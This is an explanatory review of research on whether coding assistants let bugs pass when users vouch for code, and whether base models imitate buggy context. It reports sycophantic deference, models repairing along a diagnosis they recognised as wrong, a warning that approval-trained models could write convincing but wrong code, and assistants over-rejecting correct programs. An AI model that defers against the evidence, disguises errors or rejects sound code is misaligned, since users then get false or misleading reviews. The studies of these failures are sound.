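# Do chat assistants accept buggy code when the user says it is correct?

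## What counts as accepting buggy code, and how it is measured

Programmers use chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to document, review and repair code. Sometimes the code contains a bug, but the programmer may think it is correct and tell the assistant so. The assistant can then point out the bug or let it pass. Researchers can test how often assistants let bugs pass and whether their training is to blame, but the results depend a good deal on what counts as letting a bug pass.

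Take a short Python function for the median of a list of numbers:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs)//2]
```

Python numbers the positions in a list from 0, and `//` divides and rounds down. For [1, 2, 3] the function picks position 1 and returns 2, which is right. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it picks position 2 and returns 3, but the answer should be 2.5, because the median of an even number of values is the mean of the middle two. The function works on every list of odd length, so a few tests on such lists would not reveal the bug. It fails on lists of even length unless the two middle values are equal.

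Suppose a user pastes a function into a chat and writes, "I'm a senior engineer, this is tested, just add a docstring." (A docstring is the short description at the top of a Python function.) The words before the request are a vouching claim, a statement that the accompanying code is correct, tested or written by an expert.

Explicit approval means the assistant says the function looks good and supplies the docstring "Return the median of xs." Silent compliance means it supplies the same docstring without commenting on the code. This is hardly better for the user, since the file now contains a false description as well as a bug. To give a proper warning, the assistant writes the docstring and adds that the function returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], where the median is 2.5. It need not refuse the task, but it has to identify the bug clearly enough for the user to check it.

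Some replies neither clearly accept the bug nor clearly warn about it. For example, a docstring could read "For lists of even length, returns the higher of the two middle values." This is accurate, and `median_high` in Python's standard library does the same thing on purpose. It is a matter of judgment whether such a docstring warns the user or just documents the bug as normal behaviour, so a study has to decide how to classify these replies before it counts any.

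The user may also notice the 3 and propose a repair, saying that the index is off by one and should be `len(xs)//2 - 1`. With that change, [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 2, which is still wrong, and [1, 2, 3] gives 1, where the original function correctly gave 2. An assistant that applies this fix leaves the old bug in place and breaks cases that used to work. The correct repair returns the mean of the two middle values when the length is even.

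### Base models, chat assistants and sycophancy

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text or code. It does not reliably answer requests. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows one treating an instruction as text to complete. Given the median function and the user's message, a base model might write a docstring, another forum post or more code. The failure to look for in a base model is therefore buggy-context imitation instead, which means writing worse code when the prompt already contains buggy code.

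Instruction tuning is further training on examples, which *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of evaluating base models, describes as pairs of an instruction and the response the model should give. Preference training then uses triples of an instruction, a preferred response and a rejected one. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preferred and rejected answers directly, without a second model, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains in an overview for engineers. A chat assistant is a model that has had instruction tuning and, usually, preference training.

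Preference training may teach assistants to accept buggy code. In the median function example, if the people who compare replies prefer the one that just adds the docstring to the one that contradicts a senior engineer, training will favour the first. There is evidence of such an effect outside code. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the open model OLMo 3 more than doubled after the DPO stage of training.

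Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, describe sycophancy as siding with a user over the truth. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use a stricter definition for matters of fact: a model is sycophantic when a user's unsupported and mistaken belief moves its answer away from the one it would otherwise have given. Under that definition, a docstring that doesn't mention a bug is not enough to show that the assistant was sycophantic. We would also need to know whether it would have mentioned the bug to a user who made no claim about the code.

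### Why an assistant might let the bug pass

The simplest explanation is that the model did not detect the bug. `xs[len(xs)//2]` is a familiar expression, and a model that does not work through an even-length list may mistake it for a correct median. If so, the user's seniority has no effect, and the model would miss the bug even if nobody had vouched for the code.

Alternatively, the model may have taken the claim as evidence. Senior engineers who test their code probably produce fewer bugs, and a model can reflect that without any tendency to please. Shapira and colleagues tested this on four frontier models with multiple-choice questions, none of them about reviewing code. They added a statement endorsing a wrong answer and varied who made it. The models followed the wrong answer more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it was the user's own belief,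 and more often as the source's stated past accuracy rose. In one condition, the researchers told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, and in another, that the user would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by similar amounts in both.

That result is evidence against the idea that the model detects the bug but calls the code correct to please the reader. The habit could still come from preference training, which could have taught the model to give users' assertions too much weight in general, even when the user isn't reading the output.

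The remaining possibility is that the model detected the bug and went along anyway. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) tested a case close to the wrong median fix in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*. They had five models repair 538 short Python programs. In one condition, they gave the models an assertive diagnosis, in the style of a senior developer, that blamed the wrong part of the program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 485 programs when the diagnosis was right and 323 when it was wrong. In a separate request, they showed each model the wrong diagnosis and asked whether it pointed at the real cause. The models overwhelmingly said it did not.

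This is less conclusive than it looks. A model that recognises a bad diagnosis when asked about it may not have assessed it while writing the repair. Part of the gap between 485 and 323 also arises because a correct diagnosis helps. Comparing the wrong diagnosis with no diagnosis is fairer, and the three open-weight models did worse with the wrong diagnosis than with none. The diagnosis was also an instruction to change particular code, so a model could have followed it without judging whether the diagnosis was right.

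A model can describe a bug and still accept the code even when there is no user to please. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of patches to Django, a Python web framework, with no message from the patch's author. The reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times. Language models classified the feedback and found that it named the defect in 111 of those reviews. Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue that the patch was meant to resolve may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. Similarly, a reviewer might notice that the median function returns the higher middle value for even-length lists, but accept it because nobody specified what it should do with them. So "saw it and went along" includes some defensible decisions as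 well as sycophancy.

### When a user's word is good evidence

Suppose half of the programs users show to an assistant are buggy, and users say the code is correct for 90% of the correct programs and 60% of the buggy ones. Out of 1,000 programs, they would vouch for 450 correct ones and 300 buggy ones. The user's claim therefore lowers the probability of a bug from 0.5 to 300/750, or 0.4, and an assistant that ignored it would be discarding information. If users vouched for buggy and correct programs at the same rate, the probability would stay at 0.5.

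This is Bayes' rule, and Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) used it in *BASIL* to test for sycophancy. They asked models for the probability of an outcome before and after some evidence, and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome held and if it did not. From these answers they calculated what the model's later probability should have been. They also compared prompts in which the user held an opinion with prompts in which an unnamed third party held it, and measured sycophancy as the extra shift towards the user. They found such shifts across several models, on forecasts of conversations and on moral and cultural judgments. This comparison would be harder to interpret for code, because a user who wrote and tested the median function may well know more about it than a stranger does, so giving the user's word some extra weight would be reasonable.

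An assistant can check code, which it cannot do with a moral judgment. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six current models on judging short Python and Java programs against a written requirement, with nobody vouching for the programs. After corrections to the benchmark's labels, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones when they gave only a verdict. If a reviewer with these error rates reports a bug in one of the 1,000 programs in the example, the program is buggy with probability 0.96 when we don't know whether the user vouched for it, and 0.95 when we know the user did. The second figure assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to which programs users vouch for. On that assumption, the user's claim adds very little once the code has been reviewed, though it was somewhat informative before.

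For the median function, even that small difference disappears, because the input [1, 2, 3, 4] is enough to settle whether the code is correct. A user's claim counts for more when the assistant cannot check it, for instance when a function calls a company's internal service and the user says the service never returns an empty list.

### Error rates, neutral prompts and correct programs

The false acceptance rate is the share of buggy programs that a model judges correct or passes without a warning. The false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that it judges buggy. Shen and colleagues call these errors "false success" and "false alarm". Both rates are easy to count when the prompt asks for a verdict, as Farrag's did with YES or NO. When the prompt asks for something else, such as a docstring, somebody has to read the reply and decide whether it contains a warning. The two methods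 can give different results. The 111 Django reviews that named the defect but passed the patch all count as false acceptances when scored by verdict, although a developer who read the feedback would have learned of the problem.

A false acceptance rate under a vouching claim is, by itself, weak evidence of the claim's effect. An assistant that lets the median bug pass in 40% of trials with the senior engineer's message might also do so in 40% of trials without it. Measuring the effect requires a comparison with a neutral prompt, which keeps the same request and code but removes the vouching claim. In this example, the neutral prompt is "just add a docstring". It must keep the word "just", which narrows the task and may by itself discourage a warning.

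Small differences like these have misled researchers before. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited SycEval, a benchmark that compares a user's objection before the model answers with one after it. SycEval attributed the difference in results to timing, but in its milder versions only the early objection named a particular answer. Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition and found that naming an answer raised agreement with the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. With naming held equal, the effect of timing reversed in three of five runs. Their models were small and their questions were not about code, but a coding study can have the same problem if the message that vouches for the code also changes the task or restricts the form of the reply.

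Where the claim appears also matters. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), which studies language models as judges of code, distinguishes "authority bias", where a comment implies that an expert wrote the code, from "self-declared correctness bias", where the code carries a label such as "Correct code". In both, the claim is in a comment inside the program. Anyone may have written that comment, and the person asking for the review may not agree with it, so these tests give only indirect evidence of how an assistant would respond to the senior engineer's message.

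Correct programs are the other control. A test needs both buggy and correct programs because an assistant could avoid accepting bugs by flagging everything, or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing. A full test of the median example therefore has four cases, the buggy function and the repaired one, each with and without the claim. Some measures leave part of this out. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) studies signs of poor design in code and reports a "decision flip rate" of up to 72% when the prompt's framing became biased. A flip rate shows that the framing changed verdicts, but it counts a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong.

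Results from tasks other than coding show that a model can score low on sycophancy because it is stubborn, rejecting correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, where half of the users' suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 accepted 21% of the suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 78%. When the suggestions came from a trustworthy source, Opus still accepted only 27%, against 98% for Sonnet. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that an adjustment to a model's internal activations, meant to reduce sycophancy, also cut agreement with correct statements of fact by 30% under a neutral prompt.

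All of these rates depend on labels marking which programs are buggy, and the labels can be wrong. If a benchmark tested the median function only on odd-length lists, it would label the function correct and count a model's rejection of it as false, even if the model had caught the bug. Farrag found faults of this kind in an existing benchmark. The released checking code for one set of programs defined test assertions but never ran them. Later counterexamples exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit. When the models also had to explain and fix the code, they rejected 20.3% of supposedly correct programs under the original scoring and 5.9% under the corrected labels.

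### Discrimination and readiness to flag

Two error rates can rise and fall together, so it helps to separate how well a model tells buggy from correct code from how ready it is to complain. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study observers, supplies a measure for each. Call a flag on a buggy program a hit and a flag on a correct one a false alarm. The hit rate is then one minus the false acceptance rate, and the false alarm rate is the false rejection rate. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

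d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)) / 2

The function z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2% becomes about −2. The theory assumes that each program gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a bug, and that the reviewer flags the program when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, d', is the distance between the average evidence from buggy programs and the average from correct ones. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. When c is positive, the reviewer is less likely to flag a program than if the threshold were at the midpoint.

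In an invented example, an assistant given a neutral prompt flags 80% of buggy programs and 10% of correct ones. The table shows two possible results when users say the code is correct.

| | Flags on buggy code | Flags on correct code | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Vouching claim, all flags become rarer | 60% | 2% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Vouching claim, only hits become rarer | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

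The false acceptance rate doubles from 20% to 40% in both cases, so a study that used only buggy programs could not distinguish them. In the first case, d' barely changes while c rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The assistant separates buggy from correct code about as well as before, but it now needs much more evidence before it reports a bug. In the second case, d' falls to 1.5, so the user's claim has made the assistant's verdicts less informative. This might happen if the assistant read code less carefully when the user said it was correct.

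Some rise in c is reasonable, because the claim is some evidence that the code is correct. Under the theory, if both kinds of error are equally bad, the best c is the natural logarithm of the odds that a program is correct, divided by d'. When half of the programs are buggy, the odds are even and the best c is 0. If a claim that the code is correct lowers the probability of a bug to 0.4, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the best c is about 0.2. A reasonable assistant would therefore raise c by about 0.2 on hearing the senior engineer's claim, but the assistant in the invented example raised it by 0.7. The excess is too much deference, although we can't tell from these numbers whether the assistant overrated the claim or detected the bugs and did not report them.

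Real models with similar scores do differ in this way. On a test of when to call an outside tool, Dong and colleagues found that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. They also warn that a criterion calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples in the benchmark. Values of c from different sets of programs therefore cannot be compared, and the safe comparison is between neutral and vouched versions of the same programs.

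The criterion also reflects any bias a model has toward a particular word. When Dong and colleagues reversed their question so that "No" meant acting, they found that the apparent reluctance to act in four of the 16 models they tested was mostly a tendency to answer "No". A code study can guard against this by asking in half of its trials whether the median function is correct, and in the other half whether it contains a bug.

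## Completion tests: what models do when the code before them is buggy

Since a base model does not reliably answer questions, researchers put buggy code in its prompt and test what it writes next. The best-known tests date from 2021 to 2023 and used models much less capable than current ones. The tests are still useful mainly because they isolate text prediction. Nobody had trained these models to please a user, so any bad code they wrote had another cause.

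### Why bugs tend to follow bugs

Base models learn from public code, where a file with one bug is more likely than average to contain others, if only because the same person wrote the rest of it. Training on prediction rewards a model for reproducing the patterns in its data, including unwanted ones, so a model that continues buggy code with more bugs may match its training data better than one that always writes the best code it can. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) calls this behavior "unwanted imitation".

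A made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose half of all programmers are careful and get 10% of their functions wrong, while the other half are careless and get 50% wrong, so that 30% of all functions are buggy. If the first three functions in a file are buggy, the author is almost certainly careless, and the fourth has about a 50% chance of a bug. If the first three are correct, the chance is about 16%. A perfect predictor of this code would write bugs about three times as often after three buggy functions as after three correct ones, even if it could write correct functions in both cases.

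*Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a systematic review, found 14 papers that link faulty training examples to incorrect generated code. Repeating a bug learned in training differs from buggy-context imitation, which depends on the prompt. A model that learned a bug in training may write it even when the code in the prompt is flawless.

### The Codex test

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) ran the test that later work usually cites. They tested Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI had trained further on Python code from GitHub, with no assistant training. The test, HumanEval, is a set of 164 hand-written problems. In each one, the model gets a function's header and docstring and writes the rest, which is then checked by running tests. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems with a single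 attempt at each.

To test buggy contexts, the researchers took 30 of these problems and wrote a subtly wrong solution to each. They then presented a new problem after three correct functions, after three functions with subtle bugs, or with no finished functions before it. The finished functions included their docstrings. One of the published buggy examples should list the planets between two given planets. It works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury, because it assumes the first planet is closer to the sun.

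The new problem was never one of the three in the prompt, so the bugs were in other functions and a correct solution from Codex was still possible.

Codex wrote worse code after the buggy functions than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Chen and colleagues show this in a graph but give no numbers. In some prompts they added a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs. This helped a little, but most of the gap remained. McKenzie and colleagues point out that larger models still wrote correct code more often than smaller ones after buggy functions.

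The growth of the gap with model size is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the larger models had higher scores to begin with. Under ordinary conditions, the smallest Codex model, with 12 million parameters, solved 2% of HumanEval, and the largest solved nearly 29%. If buggy context had reduced every model's score by the same fraction, the gap in percentage points would still have widened with size.

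Chen and colleagues expected the problem to persist, and perhaps get worse, with more data, parameters and training time. McKenzie and colleagues classed the Codex result as unwanted imitation and thought it hard to predict how failures of that type would change in larger models.

### Misalignment or confusion?

Chen and colleagues called the result misalignment, meaning that the model could do what the user wanted but did something else. When a model produces buggy code for a user who would prefer correct code, they call it misaligned only if it can write the correct code and can tell whether a user wants correct or buggy code.

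Their evidence for the first condition was that Codex wrote fewer bugs after correct functions. For the second, they pointed to the comment asking for correct code and assumed, without testing it, that a little further training would teach Codex to detect such an instruction.

They also considered another explanation: three subtly broken functions in a row might be so unlike the training data that Codex could not write good code after them, which would make the failure one of robustness. They replied that GitHub contains plenty of poor code, and that they had designed the bugs to be ordinary, such as off-by-one errors, single-character typos, and code that runs but gives the wrong answer. This is plausible, but they did not measure how unusual their prompts were. Tidy docstrings with worked examples, each followed by code that contradicts them, may be much rarer on GitHub than poor code in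 general.

Codex also did worse with no finished functions in the prompt than with correct ones, so the gap between correct and buggy prompts comes partly from correct examples helping and only partly from buggy ones hurting. The imitation account can explain both effects, since correct functions suggest a careful author and buggy ones suggest a careless one.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues listed measures that might stop models from imitating buggy code in their context, including removing buggy code from the training data, labelling training code by quality and then asking for the "high quality" label, and training on human preferences (RLHF). They added that people judging the code might need testing tools to reward the right answers. They also warned that a capable but misaligned model trained on user approval might write code that looks good even on careful inspection but is wrong.

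### Bugs inside the unfinished function

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) moved the bug into the function the model had to complete. They tested two families of open code models, CodeGen and InCoder, on two new datasets.

Each unfinished function in buggy-HumanEval comes from a correct HumanEval solution with one operator reversed, for example `+` changed to `-` or `==` to `!=`. If the altered solution failed a test, it was cut off somewhere after the reversed operator. The dataset contains 1,896 of these unfinished functions from 107 problems, each paired with the same beginning without the reversal.

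Buggy-FixEval has more natural bugs. It uses pairs of programming contest submissions in which a user's program failed and the same user's later version passed. The researchers kept the first half of each program and required the halves in each pair to differ by fewer than 20 characters, so that the difference was probably a repair and not a rewrite. After they removed unsuitable pairs by hand, 292 remained.

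Pass@1 is the probability that a single completion passes every test. For the four smaller models, pass@1 fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1% on buggy-HumanEval, and from 24.1–37.8% to 1.2–4.3% on buggy-FixEval, when the code they had to complete was buggy. A larger model, CodeGen-16B, did little better.

| Model | Dataset | Correct beginning | Buggy beginning | Beginning removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
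| CodeGen-350M | buggy-HumanEval | 43.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| CodeGen-2B | buggy-HumanEval | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| CodeGen-16B | buggy-HumanEval | 68.9% | 4.4% | 20.2% |
| InCoder-1B | buggy-HumanEval | 41.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| InCoder-6B | buggy-HumanEval | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| CodeGen-350M | buggy-FixEval | 27.6% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| CodeGen-2B | buggy-FixEval | 37.8% | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| CodeGen-16B | buggy-FixEval | 49.4% | 8.0% | 17.6% |
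| InCoder-1B | buggy-FixEval | 24.1% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| InCoder-6B | buggy-FixEval | 32.3% | 1.8% | 6.4% |

Every model did better when the partial solution was removed than when a single reversed operator made it buggy.

Dinh and colleagues inspected failures by CodeGen-2B and found two common patterns. In the more frequent one, the model ignored the bug. One problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The correct solution avoids comparing a number with itself by checking `if idx != idx2`. The buggy beginning has `if idx == idx2` instead, so it compares each number only with itself. After either beginning, the model's most common completion was to return True if the distance is below the threshold. With the bug, the distance is always 0, so the function returns True for practically any list. The most common completion was the same with and without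 the bug in 90% of the cases they examined.

In the other pattern, the completion changed but did not work around the bug. For example, one function should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, but its buggy beginning tests for `balance >= 0` instead of `balance < 0`. The model wrote a different completion than usual, but the function still failed. Dinh and colleagues suggest that code which compensates for such a mistake is rare in the training data.

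Neither pattern is clearly imitation. The researchers took CodeGen-2B's completions of buggy beginnings and attached them to the correct beginnings. On buggy-HumanEval, this raised pass@1 from 3.1% to 40.8%, compared with 54.9% for completions written after correct beginnings. Most of the drop caused by the buggy beginnings therefore came from completions that suited the function the programmer meant to write but failed when the bug was left in. The remaining 14 points may include some imitation of the buggy code, but they may also include completions that had adapted to the reversed operator and didn't work with the correct one.

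On buggy-FixEval the same swap gave only 4.6%, so the completions mostly failed with either beginning. Imitation would produce that result, but so would a mismatch between the two programs, since real contest entries can differ in more than one place.

Completion is also harder than review, because a reviewer only has to point to the faulty line, while a model completing code can only add text after it. If the median function already ends with `return xs[len(xs)//2]`, no line added below that inside the function will run. The model could define a second `median` underneath, which Python would then use, but programmers rarely write that and a text predictor rarely will either.

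Some buggy beginnings can still be completed correctly. After `if idx == idx2:`, one successful completion added `continue`, which skips to the next pair, and put the comparison after the `if` block.

The researchers also had models rewrite the most suspicious line before completing the function. They found that line by looking for places where the code's actual token was much less probable than the model's top-ranked token. This located the bug in about 82% of cases on buggy-HumanEval and 53% on buggy-FixEval, so a model's token probabilities can reveal a bug even when its completions don't account for it. Rewriting the line raised CodeGen-2B's pass@1 on buggy-HumanEval to 24.9%, but lowered its pass@1 on correct beginnings from 54.9% to 49.6%.

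### Mistakes that programmers once made

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested whether models repeat historical bugs. They used 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real defects in open-source Java projects and their repairs. Each prompt contained the code before the buggy line but not the line itself. The researchers compared the first line the model wrote with the historical bug and with its repair. This measures how often a model makes the mistake a programmer once made at the same place, not whether it imitates buggy code in the prompt.

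The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and four open models (CodeLlama-13B, Gemma-7B, StarCoder2-15B and CodeGen-350M). They could not run single lines of code, so they scored each line by its textual similarity to the historical bug and to its repair. They counted a line as buggy if it was identical to the bug, or if it was similar to the bug and closer to it than to the repair. Some of the lines counted as buggy may have been harmless, although the scoring agreed with ten human volunteers in 83.7% of the cases the volunteers judged.

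On average, each model produced 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, and the rest resembled neither version. Models did better on ordinary code from the same projects. GPT-4 matched the correct line exactly in 29.85% of those cases, compared with 12.27% of the cases where there had been a bug.

Guo and colleagues report that 44.44% of the models' buggy lines were identical to the historical bug, but the counts in their table give about 40% (415 of 1,043). Those 415 lines make up 11% of everything the models wrote. The share of buggy lines that matched the historical bug ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o reproduced the exact bug 152 times and the exact repair 151 times.

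GPT-4o's repetition of bugs in Defects4J probably reflects memory more than a special tendency to repeat bugs. Defects4J is old and widely used, and the buggy and fixed versions of its code are both public. Guo and colleagues also tested ConDefects, a set of bugs from October 2021 to September 2023 that models were less likely to have seen. There, GPT-4o reproduced the exact bug in 6% of cases, compared with 28% on Defects4J. Exact copies made up about a fifth of its buggy lines on ConDefects, much the same as for Gemma-7B.

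*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) examines the role of memory more directly. It tests newer base models, StarCoder2, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3, whose training data include The Stack v2, a public collection of code. The researchers searched this collection for the buggy and repaired versions of 16,899 one-statement Java bugs. They found neither version for 67% of the bugs, only the repaired version for 14% and only the buggy version for 7%.

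Each model then received the code before the buggy line and generated five completions. In all of these groups, the models reproduced the bug much more often than the fix, even when only the fix was in the training data. The tendency was strongest when only the bug was in the training data, so memorization contributes to it but does not fully explain it.

How the bugs were selected may explain much of the rest. The dataset contains only lines that a programmer got wrong and somebody later corrected, so each buggy line is one that a person found natural to write there. A model that imitates programmers will often write it too. Al-Kaswan and colleagues raise this possibility. They also found little difference between StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, so they did not see the growth with model size found in the Codex test, though the two tests measure different things.

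The same researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two versions. When they compared each version's least probable token, the repair's was more probable in 68–79% of pairs. They take this as a sign that the models have learned that the repair should be more probable, even though sampling often yields the bug. That conclusion depends on the measure, because the split was close to even on perplexity, which averages over all the tokens in the line. StarCoder2-7B gave the repair lower perplexity in 51% of pairs when both versions were in the training data, and in 57% when neither was.

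### Newer chat models

*SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security in AI coding tools, includes new experiments that come closest to repeating the Codex test on chat models. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Llama 4. Each prompt contained one of 200 real C or C++ functions, either in its vulnerable form or after a security patch, and asked for new code. The functions covered 75 types of vulnerability. The instructions ranged from following the example's style loosely to copying its patterns exactly.

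Replacing the patched function with the vulnerable one raised the rate of vulnerable output by only 1.0 to 5.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn vulnerabilities from the prompt. A small effect is still possible, because an average of 47.8 vulnerabilities per model appeared only after the vulnerable version and 31.2 only after the patched one. They also report a baseline rate of vulnerable output of 45%, so the models often wrote insecure code whichever version they were shown.

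Bugs seem to do more harm when they are in the code the model has to work on. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested how well models adapt existing code to a new context where parts of it are wrong. GPT-4o succeeded in 53.2% of these tasks, compared with 68.7% when it completed the code from scratch. DeepSeek-V3's rates were 53.2% and 71.1%. GPT-4o's success rate fell most on tasks the study classes as dependency problems, from 68.8% to 43.8%. The models were supposed to change the faulty code, so the restriction that made Dinh and colleagues' task so hard does not explain these drops.

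These two studies suggest that recent chat models copy flaws from an example less readily than Codex did, but still do worse when they start from buggy code. The studies don't show whether assistant training made the difference, because neither compares a chat model with its own base model, and the newer models are also larger and have different training data. Wu and colleagues also gave one example per prompt, while Chen and colleagues gave three. In addition, Wu and colleagues looked at security flaws, which models may handle differently from code that gives wrong answers.

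### How a conversation differs

None of the completion tests includes a user who vouches for the code. The closest thing to a user's message is the comment in the Codex prompts, which is a warning that the earlier code may contain bugs. A base model can also continue a user's stated opinion with agreement, but a prompt made up of functions and docstrings contains no such opinion. So a base model that follows the faulty median function with a faulty function for quartiles has not deferred to anyone.

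The tests also give the model no good way to warn anyone about a bug. It could write a comment such as `# wrong for lists of even length`, as programmers do, but comments don't affect the score in a test that only runs the code. A version of Codex that OpenAI trained to write docstrings produced "This test is not correctly written and it's not my solution", which is another example of imitation. Guo and colleagues told the models to return only the continuation, without additional comments. A chat assistant can put a warning in its reply.

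A completion score cannot be used as a false acceptance rate. CodeGen-2B had a pass@1 of 3.1%, but it never gave a verdict on any of the buggy programs, so the score does not mean that it would accept 97% of them as a reviewer. A fair comparison between a base model and a chat assistant needs a task that both can do. Researchers could show both models the same function and measure how much probability each gives to "correct" and to "buggy" as the next word.

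## Neutral tests: how often assistants miss bugs when nobody vouches for the code

Unlike a base model, a chat assistant can usually answer when asked whether a program is correct. In a neutral review test, nobody vouches for the code. Researchers show the assistant a program and a description of what it should do, ask whether the program is correct, and compare the answer with the results of running the program. The false acceptance rate in this test is the baseline for measuring the effect of a user's claim that the code is correct.

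### Models that rejected too much

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 492 short Python programs written by three AI tools, 258 of which were wrong. When the prompt described the task, GPT-4o judged only 68.5% of the programs correctly and Gemini only 63.9%. Calling every program wrong would have scored 52.4%.

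Both models are now old, so these scores don't describe current assistants. But Gemini's accuracy fell to about 56% when the researchers left out the description, and that may still matter. Users who paste in a function and ask for a docstring often give no description either, so the assistant has to work out what the code should do from a name like `median`.

Gemini was more likely to pass wrong programs, and GPT-4o was more likely to reject correct ones. GPT-4o approved only 42.1% of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, which are supposed to be correct. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) studied this tendency to reject correct code, which they call overcorrection. They paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 tasks from three public benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). Five models judged the programs under three prompts. The shortest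 required only a yes or no, the second added an explanation, and the longest also required corrected code if the answer was no.

Most of the models rejected programs much more often with the longest prompt. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict and 73.2% when it also had to give an explanation and a fix. The number of buggy HumanEval programs it accepted fell from four to none.

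### The replication

Farrag's November 2026 study, whose corrected error rates appeared earlier, replicated this one with the same programs and prompts. It added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks and tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Flash.

The table compares the two studies. In each cell, the first figure is for the verdict-only prompt and the second is for the explain-and-fix prompt. The d' values are approximate because they come from the average rates.

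| Models and labels | False acceptance | False rejection | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 11.5% → 7.9% | 41.9% → 60.7% | 1.4 → 1.1 |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 6.8% → 5.6% | 14.9% → 20.3% | 2.5 → 2.4 |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 1.0% → 0.8% | 10.6% → 16.0% | 3.6 → 3.4 |
| Farrag's six models, corrected labels | 1.0% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 5.9% | 4.1 → 4.0 |

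For the audited labels, Farrag kept only programs whose labels agreed with the strongest public tests. For the corrected labels, Farrag then checked disputed programs against their written requirements. This check may make the false rejection rate look slightly too low, because Farrag searched for hidden defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

With the original labels in both studies, d' for the verdict-only prompt rose from 1.4 to 2.5. Newer models probably account for much of this increase, although Farrag also changed the sampling settings and the system prompt. The further rise to 4.1 comes from using a cleaner set of programs.

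Some of the apparent misses were programs whose only fault was indentation, which the prompts told the models to ignore. Of the 528 distinct "buggy" MBPP programs, 277 did not compile, mostly because of indentation errors. Once Farrag restored the indentation, 28 of these were identical to a correct program. The original scoring counted accepting one of those 28 as a false acceptance, even though the model had followed its instructions.

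Some programs labeled correct were also wrong. One is supposed to return the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returns 6, but the factorial of 6 is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

The longer prompt raised false rejection on every set of labels, but on the corrected labels it hardly changed d'. The criterion c moved from about −0.3 to −0.4, so asking for an explanation and a fix mainly made the models more likely to call code buggy. The request for a fix may suggest that the code is wrong. One possible reason assistants edit correct code, according to Farrag, is that they tend to accept the premise of a request. If so, the same tendency that might lead an assistant to accept a user's buggy code can also lead it to reject correct code.

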